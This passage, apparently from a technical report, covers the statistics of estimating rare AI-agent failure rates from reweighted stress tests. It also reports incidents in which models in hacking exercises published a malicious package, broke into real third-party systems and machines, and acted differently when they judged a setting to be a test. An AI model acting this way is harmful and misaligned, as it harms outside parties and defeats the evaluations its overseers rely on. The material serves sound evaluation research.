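In the coding-agent example with three strata, each test episode of ordinary work has a weight of 4.85, so a single failure there would add 485 per 100,000 to an estimate of 49. Suppose the agent's true failure rate on ordinary work is one in 10,000 episodes. Ordinary work then accounts for about 10 failures per 100,000 deployment episodes. A test with 200 ordinary episodes has a 98% chance of producing none of these failures, which leaves the estimate somewhat too low, and a 2% chance of producing one, which overstates their contribution fiftyfold and makes the estimate far too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is correct, but the evaluator runs the test only once.

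### Judge errors carry the same weights

False alarms by the judge in ordinary episodes count just as heavily. If the judge wrongly reports a failure in 0.1% of clean episodes, the 200 ordinary episodes will contain 0.2 false alarms on average, which adds 97 per 100,000, twice the estimate. The other two strata add about 3 more.

The total of 100 per 100,000 is the judge's false-positive rate. Because the weights average 1, reweighting leaves a constant false-positive rate unchanged, however the evaluator skewed the test. The problem is easy to overlook because one false alarm among 103 failures looks harmless in the raw results. Keeping the expected addition below 5 per 100,000 would require a false-positive rate below one in 20,000. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the judge meets this requirement would take 60,000 clean episodes without a false alarm.

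The Rogan–Gladen correction for classifier errors doesn't help much here. It would subtract about 100 per 100,000, but there is an 82% chance that the ordinary episodes contain no false alarms, in which case the corrected estimate would be about −50 per 100,000.

Human review works better because so few failures carry large weights. The three failures in stratum B (deletion with a clear scope) make up 59% of the estimate, and the 100 in stratum C (cleanup with an unclear scope) make up the rest. A reviewer could read every reported failure in A and B and a random 20 from C, then scale C's contribution by the share of those 20 that the reviewer confirms. But reading only reported failures can't raise the estimate, because it can't find failures the judge missed. A missed failure in A matters as much as one reported wrongly, so the reviewer should also read the 200 ordinary transcripts, or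 a random sample of them if they are long.

Review also reveals mistakes in the definition of failure, which can account for the whole count when failures are rare. Reichherzer and colleagues, whose ALE method estimates how often a fine-tuned model writes insecure code, used a benchmark's automatic tests to judge the code. In one task, those tests failed some programs that handled a malicious file safely but did not catch the resulting error message. Direct counts for two versions of the model had found five failures in 50,000 answers and eight in 100,000, and all 13 were of this kind.

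### How fast weights use up a sample

The usual summary of how uneven a set of weights is comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This effective sample size is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give about the same precision. It equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. The coding agent's 1,000 episodes have an effective sample size of 212, little more than the number of ordinary episodes (200), because the other 800 have almost no weight.

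When a program draws the scenarios with known probabilities, the evaluator can work out this loss before running anything. In a large test, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about $n$ divided by the average squared weight. A feature with natural frequency $p$ that appears in a share $q$ of the test multiplies the average squared weight by

$$\frac{p^2}{q} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-q},$$

and if the features are independent, the factors multiply. The three features in the coding example, with natural frequencies of 1%, 5% and 2%, each set to 50%, give factors of 1.96, 1.81 and 1.92. Their product is 6.8, so 1,000 episodes are worth about 147. With twelve features of natural frequency 1%, each set to 50%, the product is $1.96^{12}$, or about 3,200, and 1,000 episodes are worth 0.3 of one.

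The effective sample size of 0.3 describes the test design. The formula never gives a value below 1 when applied to the weights from an actual test. Scenarios with none of the twelve features make up 89% of deployment, but the generator produces one only once in 4,096 draws, so about 78% of tests with 1,000 episodes would contain none of them. The correct average weight is 1, and no test of this size would come close to it. Without any of these scenarios, the average would typically be about 0.12. A single one would have a weight of 3,631 and raise the average to nearly 4.

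Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is the average logarithm of the weight over deployment episodes. Under conditions that often hold in large systems, the sample needed for an accurate estimate is about $e^D$. With far fewer episodes the estimate can easily be badly wrong, and with far more it is reliable. Each independent feature adds its own amount to $D$, so each one multiplies the required sample. For the twelve features, $D$ is 7.6 and $e^D$ is about 2,100. (The theorem locates the threshold only roughly, here to within a factor of about five.) With 24 such features the threshold is about 4.4 million episodes.

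Kish's formula corresponds to a different distance, the chi-squared divergence, which equals the average squared weight minus 1. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from both divergences and from two symmetric distances, and finds that the divergences give the stricter requirements.

### Measuring the weights of the failures

Kish's formula uses every episode's weight but ignores which episodes failed, so it can overstate or understate how precisely a test measures a rare failure. A test of 1,000 episodes drawn at natural frequencies has equal weights and therefore an effective sample size of 1,000, but if the true failure rate is 49 per 100,000, there is a 61% chance that the test contains no failures. The stress test has an effective sample size of only 212, but its standard error is 17 per 100,000, and matching that by sampling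 at natural frequencies would take about 17,000 episodes. This comparison assumes that ordinary work never fails. If it might, the effective sample size of 212 is a better guide to the test's precision.

The variance of the reweighted rate $\hat r$ shows what matters. With failures scored $y=1$ and the true deployment rate written $r$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{n}\left(E[w^2 y] - r^2\right),$$

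in which clean episodes drop out of the first term, however heavy they are. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* therefore also applies Kish's formula to the failures alone:

$$n_{\text{eff, failures}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 y_i}.$$

The coding agent's 103 failures give an estimate only as precise as 8.4 equally weighted failures would. The relative error of a count of 8.4 is about $1/\sqrt{8.4}$, or 34%, which matches the standard error of 17 on an estimate of 49. The paper divides this effective count by the number of failures to get a ratio.

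The same paper splits the variance into a part that comes from having few failures and a part that comes from uneven weights among them. If $g$ is the probability of a failure in a test episode, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in deployment, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{r^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-g}{g} + \frac{\chi^2}{g}\right].$$

For the coding agent the two terms in the bracket are 8.7 and about 109, so uneven weights cause some 93% of the variance.

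Chatterjee and Diaconis also treat rare events separately. To get the ratio of the estimate to the true rate right, the divergence that matters is the one between deployment failures and the test distribution. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, sharpen this into an exact condition, which has a simple practical meaning. Pick a failure at random from those that occur in deployment, look up the weight $w$ that its situation has in the test, and compute

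$$\frac{w}{n\,r}.$$

This ratio is how much one such failure would add to the estimate if it appeared in the test, divided by the true rate. As tests get larger, the estimate converges to the true rate if and only if this ratio shrinks to zero for practically all deployment failures. If the true rate is 49 per 100,000, the ratio is 0.4% for a failure in C, 20% for one in B and about 990% for one in A.

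The largest single contribution that the test actually recorded,

$$\frac{\max_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i y_i},$$

belongs next to every reweighted rate. For the coding agent it is 20%: without any one of the failures in B, the estimate would fall from 49 to 39.

For weights in general, Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend calculating the largest weight as a share of the total weight, averaged over many simulated tests, and checking that it is below a threshold such as 0.01. An evaluator with a scenario generator can do this without running the agent, by drawing scenarios and adding up their weights. The coding agent's test would pass, since each ordinary episode has only 0.49% of the total weight. A pass means that no single episode dominates the weights, but one failure in an ordinary episode could still dominate the estimate.

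They also give a counterexample to their own diagnostic. In the agent version, one situation makes up half of deployment but comes up in the test once in a million draws, and all other situations have equal weights. Until that situation appears, the largest weight is a tiny share of the total and the effective sample size equals the number of draws. An average weight of 0.5 instead of 1 would reveal the problem, unless the evaluator had normalised the weights.

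The estimated standard error is an even worse guide. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance, there is a fixed sample size by which the estimated variance is likely to fall below it, even in problems where the estimate needs far more samples to converge. In one example, they reweighted tosses of 100 fair coins to represent coins that land heads 70% of the time. The correct answer was 1 by construction, and the estimated standard error stayed fairly small whether or not the estimate had converged.

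When weights take many different values, the Pareto shape statistic $\hat k$ gives some warning about larger weights that the sample has not yet reached. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take the $M$ largest weights, with

$$M = \min\left(\frac{n}{5},\, 3\sqrt{n}\right),$$

and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. For 1,000 episodes, $M$ is about 95. Above a cutoff $u$, the fitted density is

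$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1 + k\,\frac{w-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k-1},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $k$ sets how slowly the tail thins out. If $k$ is at least 0.5, the variance of the weights is infinite, and if it is at least 1, so is their mean. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues found weighted estimates very stable for $\hat k$ below 1/3. They could still get useful estimates up to about 0.7 by smoothing the largest weights, but above 0.7 neither the estimates nor their error bars were reliable.

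The statistic has two limitations in stress tests. First, with three strata, episodes have only three different weights, and the 95 largest weights are all 4.85, so there is no tail to fit. Second, the version Vehtari and colleagues suggest for a particular quantity of interest changes very little when the outcome is yes or no. It multiplies each weight by $\sqrt{1+y^2}$ when the outcome $y$ can be zero, which here only raises the weights of failures by 41%. An evaluator with a hundred or more failures could fit the distribution to the weights of the failures instead.

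### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies change the test distribution, so they must be applied before the test. The table compares four ways to draw 1,000 episodes when there are twelve independent features, each with a natural frequency of 1%.

| Design | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve at 50% | 3,631 | 0.3 |
| All twelve at 50%, with a 10% share of natural episodes | 10 | 103 |
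| Two at 50%, ten at natural frequency | 3.9 | 260 |
| All twelve at 10% | 3.1 | 356 |

The simplest remedy is to skew fewer features. If only two of the twelve are skewed, however, each of the other ten appears in only about 10 episodes, so the evaluator should first find out which features matter most. A milder skew on all twelve works surprisingly well. At 10%, each feature still appears in about 100 episodes, but a given pair appears together in about 10 and a given set of three in about one. If the agent fails only when several pressures coincide, that failure will rarely appear in the test.

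If a defensive mixture draws a share $\alpha$ of its episodes at natural frequencies, the weight of every episode, whichever part it came from, is

$$w(s) = \frac{p(s)}{\alpha\,p(s) + (1-\alpha)\,q(s)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

so a 10% share caps all weights at 10. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the general formula for combining any number of test distributions, which likewise has the whole mixture in the denominator. Weighting the natural episodes by 1 and the skewed ones by $p/q$ would bring the extreme weights back.

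A cap of 10 seems to use a tenth of the test's episodes, and it still lets one failure change the estimate a lot. In a test of 1,000 episodes, a failure with a weight of 10 adds 1,000 per 100,000 to the estimated failure rate. One failure would add the same amount in a plain test of 100 episodes, which is the number of natural episodes in the mixture. A test with this mixture would need about 200,000 episodes to keep any single failure below a tenth of an estimate of 49 per 100,000.

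The cap of $1/\alpha$ on an episode's weight holds only if the mixing applies to whole episodes. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes a method from NASA's Ames Research Center that draws each disturbance from a mixture of the natural distribution, with share $\alpha$, and one shifted toward failure. Mixing at each step caps each step's weight at $1/\alpha$, but a ten-step episode's weight only at $1/\alpha^{10}$, which is 10 billion when $\alpha$ is 10%. In a simulated runway example with a known failure probability of 4.0 in 10 trillion, the method used 10 million runs and estimated 3.3 in 10 trillion, with a standard error of 1.4. Plain sampling would have needed trillions of runs to see even one failure. The estimate is still only about as precise as one based on a count of five or six failures.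 Their later version uses a different sampling method that doesn't need weights.

Truncation is available after the test. Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule by Edward Ionides that cuts every weight above $\sqrt{n}$ times the average weight down to that value. For 1,000 episodes with an average weight of 1, the limit is about 32. The rule guarantees a finite variance and improves every diagnostic, but it removes real episodes from the calculation. Under the twelve-feature design at 50%, it would cut the weight of a scenario with no features from 3,631 to 32. Such scenarios would then count as 0.8% of deployment on average, although they make up 89% of it. Truncation can only lower a failure rate, which is the dangerous direction for a safety estimate. With $c$ as the limit, the bias is at most

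$$\sum_{s:\,w(s)>c} \left(p(s) - c\,q(s)\right),$$

which the evaluator can calculate from the design. For the twelve features it is 0.89, so the truncated estimate rules out almost nothing. Pareto smoothing instead replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted distribution and usually has less bias. Neither method can restore a kind of situation that the test never drew.

Coarser strata also reduce the largest weights, because merging a heavily weighted class with a lightly weighted one gives both an intermediate weight. In the three-stratum example, merging A and B cuts the largest weight from 4.85 to 2.0 and raises the effective sample size from 212 to 501. But it also raises the estimated failure rate from 49 to 619 per 100,000. The merged class failed in three of 500 test episodes, and the calculation applies this 0.6% rate to 99.9% of deployment. All three failures came from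 B, which makes up 60% of the merged class in the test but only 3% of it in deployment. Merging is safe when the classes have similar failure rates, or when the test drew them in about the same proportions as deployment. The effective sample size doesn't show whether either condition holds.

### Intervals with few or no failures

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, gives roughly 15 to 83 per 100,000 for the coding agent. It treats A's failure rate as exactly zero and is also poor for B, where it runs from below zero to 2.1%. An exact binomial interval for B's three failures in 300 episodes runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. For plain counts, Dorman and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which also gives sensible results when there are no failures. Either the exact or the Wilson interval works within one stratum, because all episodes there have the same weight.

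The evaluator can combine the three separate upper limits into one for the whole deployment. To be 95% sure that all three hold, the evaluator divides the allowed 5% error among them and calculates each at 98.3% confidence. Multiplying the limits by the natural frequencies gives about 1,970 per 100,000 for A, 90 for B and 24 for C. Their sum, about 2,080, is a valid 95% upper limit on the deployment failure rate, as long as the episodes are independent, the natural frequencies are right and the judge makes no mistakes. It is conservative because the three rates are unlikely to all be at their limits.

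When scenarios have many different weights and there are no failures, a version of the $3/n$ rule still works. The test's own failure probability is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence, and no failure can have more than the largest possible weight, so

$$r \le w_{\max}\,\frac{3}{n}.$$

Here $w_{\max}$ has to be the largest weight possible under the design, even if no sampled episode had that weight. In the eight-combination test it is 7.37, so 8,000 episodes without a failure would rule out deployment failure rates above 0.28%. With a defensive mixture the limit is $3/(\alpha n)$, the same limit the natural episodes would give on their own. Skewed scenarios therefore help estimate the failures that occur in them, but under this rule they don't tighten the overall limit when no episode fails.

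The bootstrap is a popular alternative for weighted estimates, and Dorman and colleagues use it for theirs. It draws many new samples from the observed episodes, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time. But resampling A's 200 clean episodes always gives 200 clean episodes, so A contributes zero every time, and the interval for the coding agent is roughly 20 to 90 per 100,000. If the test had no failures, the interval would run from zero to zero. The bootstrap can be useful when there are many failures and no single one has much effect on the estimate. With few failures, it mainly measures how much the estimate depends on the ones that happened to occur.

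### What goes wrong when tests miss some forms of failure

The best data on how reweighted estimates fail come from methods that skew a model's answers instead of its scenarios, because researchers could compare those estimates with large direct counts. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, though the weights on answers can be more extreme than the weights on scenarios with a few features.

ALE produces two estimates from the same batch of 1,024 skewed answers, one by extrapolation and one by reweighting. For short pieces of code, where the failure takes a single form, both were typically within about 40% of the direct count. Complete functions can be insecure in several ways, so their reweighted estimates depended on whether the skewed batch included the failures found in the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues measured this as coverage, the share of the directly counted failures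 whose exact program also appeared among the failures in the skewed batch. In the seven cases with coverage of at least 90%, the reweighted estimates were between 0.80 and 1.37 times the direct count.

In one case with no coverage, the reweighted estimate was only 1.3% of the direct count. Its 95% bootstrap interval was narrow and missed the direct count, running from 0.8% to 2.0% of it. The extrapolated estimate from the same batch was only 31% too high. In another case with no coverage, the reweighted estimate was 11 times the direct count. This kind of error occurs when one rare failure happens to turn up and determines the whole result. Measuring coverage requires the direct counts that the method is meant to replace.

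A separate experiment by the same team varied how strongly the model was skewed. At one setting, a single answer supplied 99.1% of an estimate. That answer did not appear in the batch at the next setting, and the estimate there was 283 times too low. The median error across all 35 targets at that setting was a factor of 1.33. A method's typical accuracy in validation is therefore a poor guide to its worst errors, and an evaluator with a single test cannot tell whether their estimate is close or far off.

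*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains why the diagnostics miss this. Failures that the skewed model rarely produces have the largest weights, so they would lower the effective sample size the most if they appeared, but they are also the least likely to appear. The observed effective sample size is therefore least reliable when coverage is worst. In the paper's experiments, when the skew was restrained too little, the model failed often but in only a few ways, and the estimates were far too low. Stress testers who keep refining the one scenario that produces failures run a similar risk. With the skew properly restrained, the estimates were much better. For probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true value. This test was a favorable case because the events were appearances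 of a chosen word or word fragment, which the researchers could search for directly.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* reports estimates that rested on about one failure or none. In one category of harmful requests, the direct failure rate was 0.25%. With 1,024 samples, one method found no failures, so its estimate was zero. Another had an effective sample of about one failure, and its estimate was 129% too high. Plain sampling would have produced two or three failures from the same number of samples, so neither method benefited from skewing its sampling.

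The same paper tests what happens when the definition of failure changes after sampling. The researchers skewed two methods toward stories above a toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the samples. The estimates were within 8% of the direct count for the original definition but 58% and 61% too low for the widest new one, because the samples contained too few of the milder stories that now counted as failures. The paper's own method, which samples only from the original model and gives more of its budget to promising partial answers, had errors between 1% and 14% for the widest definition. An evaluator who broadens "deletes a database" to "deletes or overwrites any user data" can rescore old transcripts, but the scenarios still concentrate on the old failure, and the new kinds may occur mostly in episodes with large weights. To estimate the broader rate, the evaluator would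 probably need new episodes sampled with the new definition in mind.

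## Test scenarios and real situations that do not match

Reweighting works only for situations that occur in both the test and the target deployment. Support mismatch, where some situations occur in only one of the two, biases the estimate when the test lacks a situation that occurs in deployment. There is then no test episode to weight, so the estimate leaves out the failures in that situation. Scenarios that occur only in the test get a weight of zero and don't affect the estimate.

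### What each kind of gap does to the estimate

A test scenario that matches no real situation wastes the episodes spent on it but does little other harm, because reweighting gives it a weight of zero. If an agent fails in all 500 runs of a scenario that could never happen, those failures don't affect the estimated failure rate in deployment, and neither would 500 runs without a failure.

Giving a scenario a weight of exactly zero requires evidence, though. Suppose reviewers label 20,000 real episodes and find none like the scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs. By the $3/n$ rule, the scenario's natural frequency could still be as high as 0.015%. At that frequency and a failure rate of 95%, it would add 14 failures per 100,000 episodes, compared with 49 in the coding agent's whole estimate.

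If the test cannot produce some real situation, the support condition fails, and on average the estimate is wrong by

$$\text{bias} = -\sum_{s:\,q(s)=0} p(s)\,f(s).$$

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove this for recommender systems, whose logs contain no reaction to items the system never showed. The error is a bias, so it would remain even with infinite data. *RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on training language models, derives the same formula for whole trajectories. This matters for agents because one unrealistic tool can exclude a large share of real episodes from the test. If a real file system returns a permission error on 1% of calls and the simulated one never does, the test leaves out 9.6% of ten-call episodes and about 40% of 50-call episodes.

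Failure rates lie between 0 and 1, so the missing amount lies between zero and the uncovered share of deployment, $U = \sum_{s:\,q(s)=0} p(s)$. Sampling error aside,

$$\hat r \;\le\; r \;\le\; \hat r + U.$$

If 0.5% of the coding agent's traffic is uncovered, and the 49 failures per 100,000 all come from the rest, the deployment rate is between 49 per 100,000, if none of the uncovered traffic fails, and 549, if all of it does. Economists associate such worst-case bounds with Charles Manski. The bounds are often disappointingly wide, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions that Cochran used the idea for surveys with missing data in 1953 and abandoned it for that reason. Sampling error widens the range further, and the earlier 95% upper limit of about 2,080 for the coding agent would rise to nearly 2,600.

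No diagnostic computed from the test results will reveal the gap. The effective sample size, the largest weight and the Pareto statistic $\hat k$ describe only episodes that the test drew. The average weight is a partial exception, because its expected value is no longer 1 when support is missing, as *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out. But with 0.5% uncovered, the expected average would be 0.995, a drop too small to detect in the earlier test of 8,000 episodes with three features at 50%, where the standard error is 0.027. More importantly, the check works only for situations on the evaluator's list. If nobody thought of a situation, the listed frequencies still add up to 1, and so the expected average weight is still 1.

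$U$ has to be estimated from deployment data. Reviewers who label a random sample of real episodes need a label for "matches no test class". If they use it for 100 of 20,000 episodes, $U$ is 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. If they use it for none, $U$ is below 0.015%, and the upper bound is only 15 per 100,000 above the estimate. Both results depend on reviewers recognizing when an episode is unusual in a way that affects the agent's behavior.

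### A combination that nobody had tested

The four cyber incidents that Anthropic confirmed in its scan of 481 million transcripts came from a mismatch between the test scenario and the real situation. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a prepared machine and retrieve a secret text. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the real internet accessible. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

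Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's live database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, searched for it, and broke into an unrelated system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a conflicting network address. It tried to abort the exercise, but the command didn't work, and it later took over a stranger's machine.

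Anthropic's earlier tests had detected milder forms of the two failings it sees in these runs, biased reasoning and recklessness. But it had never tested a cyber exercise in which the signs of simulation and reality were mixed and the task had no intended solution within its scope. Since that combination had zero probability in the tests, no reweighting of the earlier results could have included it.

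The situation combined ordinary features: a machine on a timer, a broken command, and two companies with similar names. A test can include impossible tasks and ambiguous surroundings in separate scenarios but never combine them. Twelve yes-or-no features have 4,096 combinations, and a few dozen handwritten scenarios will miss nearly all of them. A program that draws each feature independently is useful because it gives every combination some chance of appearing, but it can't produce a feature that nobody listed.

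Anthropic has since built simulated versions. In its capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a backdoored package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The figures for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%. These rates are probably overestimates of $f(s)$, because the auditing model tries to provoke misbehavior. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often these conditions arise in deployment.

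Whether the incidents count toward a rate depends on the target deployment. All of them occurred in evaluations, with the usual cyber safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. A rate for everything the company does with its models would include these runs, but a rate for a commercial product would not. The gap also appeared outside hacking exercises. Anthropic wrote ordinary software, data and operations tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted to cross in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Adding one new stratum for cyber exercises in response to the incidents would have left those tasks uncovered.

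### Weights from a classifier

An evaluator without a list of situations can estimate weights directly from transcripts, by training a classifier to tell real episodes from test episodes. Statisticians call this density-ratio estimation. If the training set contains $n_p$ deployment episodes and $n_q$ test episodes, and the classifier gives episode $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from deployment, Bayes' rule gives the weight

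$$w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}\cdot\frac{n_q}{n_p}.$$

With 50,000 real episodes and 1,000 test episodes, a test episode gets a weight of 0.02 if the classifier finds it equally likely to be real or a test. The text the classifier reads should come from before the agent's first action, as should the features that define strata.

This works when the two sets of episodes overlap substantially, and it fails when the classifier can tell them apart too easily. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this failure the density-chasm problem. If a test episode's true weight is one in a million or one in a billion, the correct label is "test" either way, so confusing the two weights adds almost nothing to the classifier's training loss, even though they differ by a factor of a thousand. Only episodes that could plausibly have come from either set provide much information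 about the ratio. In a toy problem with a narrow and a broad bell curve, Rhodes and colleagues used 10,000 samples and still got a ratio far from the true one. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers the simplest case, two bell curves of equal width with centers $2m$ standard deviations apart. To learn the ratio of their densities, the classifier needs some samples from one curve that fall on the other curve's side of the midpoint, and the sample size this requires grows exponentially with $m^2$. When the centers are ten standard deviations apart, there is a more than 99% chance that none of 1,000 samples from one curve will fall past the midpoint.

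Rhodes and colleagues saw the problem whenever the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ exceeded about 20. To solve it, they build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two originals, estimate the ratio for each neighboring pair, and multiply the results. This recovers very large ratios accurately. Even with accurate weights, however, a stress-test estimate would need about $e^D$ test episodes by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, which is 485 million when $D$ is 20.

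Another option is a bounded ratio. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) warns that classifier-based ratios can be severely biased when the overlap is poor or the two samples differ in size. It estimates $2p/(p+q)$ instead, which can never exceed 2. This is also the weight for a defensive mixture, which draws half its episodes at natural frequencies ($p$) and half from the test distribution ($q$). Weighting by it gives the deployment rate only if the evaluator runs the agent on such a mixture, so the stability comes from adding real situations to the test.

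An evaluator can check whether overlap is the problem by plotting histograms of the logarithms of the estimated ratios for the test and deployment episodes. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends these histograms because the ratios become very large or very close to zero when the distributions share little support.

Current safety tests seem easy to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of production conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

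In the group of tests for scheming, the detector labelled 99.99% of about 10,000 transcripts as evaluations and only about one as real use. If an evaluator used these two labels as strata, that one transcript would represent the 94.6% of production conversations labelled as real use. It would have a weight of about 9,500, and the effective sample size of the whole test would be 1.1. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the production data are ChatGPT conversations and many of the tests are agent tasks. But a developer who used tests and conversations from the same product would still have to remove the cues that mark the tests as evaluations.

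A cue such as a file name may have no effect on whether the agent fails, even if it perfectly separates test scenarios from real situations. Such a cue doesn't bias the results, so weighting by it only adds noise. The evaluator can train the classifier only on features that plausibly affect failure, but this risks leaving out one that matters.

Tests can also become much harder to distinguish from real use. The detector classified 5.1% of the replies that Williams and colleagues generated from real conversations as evaluations, almost the same rate as for production. For coding agents, they showed another model pairs of continuations, one real and one in which a language model had simulated the tools, and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs. When the simulator also had the original transcript, a matching copy of the code, past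 tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### When the agent notices the test

A cue that only a classifier notices is a problem for the weights. If the agent also notices it and changes its behavior, the conditional failure rate $f(s)$ itself no longer carries over to deployment, and correct weights don't help. Write $a$ for the share of runs in which the agent takes the situation for a test, $f_1$ for its failure rate in those runs and $f_0$ for its failure rate in the others. The test then measures

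$$a f_1 + (1-a) f_0,$$

and deployment has a different $a$.

GPT-5.2 reasoned about being evaluated far more often in tests than in production. In 26.8% of the scheming tests and 0.018% of production conversations, Williams and colleagues found explicit statements in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. A broader category, reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model, appeared in 62% of the scheming tests, 76% of the reward-hacking tests and 0.12% of production conversations. If an agent fails 2% of the time when it reasons this way and 10% of the time otherwise, a test where such reasoning appears in 76% of runs will measure a 3.9% failure rate, while the rate for the same situation in deployment is almost 10%.

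Models that believe their surroundings are fake can cause more harm, although the usual worry is that they become more cautious. In every run of Anthropic's capture-the-flag replication that included severe harm, the model had described its surroundings as fake in some respect. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. The incidents show that $a$ is not zero in deployment either, even though the surroundings there are real. During its real attack, Mythos 5 took only about 1% of its tool outputs as a sign of the real internet, although separate copies of the model judged 79% of the same outputs to be real when they saw them one at a time.

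Changing the cue and rerunning the agent can show whether its belief about being in a test affects its behavior. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript shortly before the model committed to the malicious package. Stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of them. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. For Opus 4.7, authorization mattered more than realism. It acted against the real company in 69% of unedited replays, 67% after it saw a record showing that the business was years old, 23% after a banner prohibiting access, and none after a note from the operator. An evaluator estimating a rate for that model should therefore define strata by how clearly the instructions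 limit the agent's authority. These replays begin partway through an episode in which the model has already misbehaved, so they are better evidence of which features matter than of the failure rate from a fresh start.

### Scenarios revised until they fail

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of their test environments, so they modified them until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers use the same results both to select a scenario and to support a conclusion about it. In their example, researchers write a scenario in which a model faces discontinuation, see no misbehavior, and keep revising until they do. Then they remove the threat, and the misbehavior becomes less common. Almost any change would have made it less common, because they had stopped revising at a version where the rate happened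 to be high. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the model was trying to preserve itself.

The same selection distorts failure rates in two ways, and rerunning the selected scenarios corrects only one of them. Suppose testers write 100 draft scenarios in which the agent's true failure rate is 2%, run each 20 times, and keep those with at least two failures. About six drafts survive, with an average observed failure rate of 11%. The excess is all due to luck, so rerunning the six would bring the rate back to about 2%.

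Suppose the drafts of a test scenario differ in their true failure rates. In a tenth of the situations in some class, the agent fails half the time, and in the rest it never fails, so the failure rate for the class is 5%. Testers who revise their drafts until they see failures will end up with scenarios from the dangerous tenth. They will measure a failure rate of 50%, and rerunning the scenarios will not correct it. Even if the class is weighted by its correct natural frequency, its contribution to the estimate will be ten times too high.

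No weight based on the class can correct this, because the surviving scenarios don't represent the real situations in their class. A correct weight would require the share of real situations that resemble the surviving scenarios, which is one in ten here, and the evaluator can't learn that share from the revisions. Likelihood-ratio weights don't help either, because they require a test probability $q(s)$ that the evaluator fixed before seeing any results. Here, a scenario's chance of being in the test depends on whether the agent failed in it.

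The evaluator can correct this by writing new scenarios for the class using a procedure that does not depend on the outcome. They could rebuild a random sample of real episodes, or fix the instructions for a scenario-writing model in advance and keep everything it produces. The revised scenarios are still useful for discovering what can go wrong.

Järviniemi and colleagues took milder precautions. They tested each revision on randomly chosen models and with random combinations of their 12 factors, instead of the combination most likely to cause trouble. They think this protects their comparisons between factors, but someone estimating a deployment rate would need stronger precautions.

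### How strange a scenario may be

Many evaluators try to reduce the mismatch by making scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a realism classifier to its auditing tool. The classifier checks whether each of the auditor's messages could believably come from a real deployment, and requests a rewrite if not, before the message reaches the model under test. This is meant to remove avoidable signs of a test, such as implausible users, inconsistent tools and obviously planted temptations. Oddities that the scenario is meant to test, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, have to stay. Anthropic admits that the boundary between the two is not always clear.

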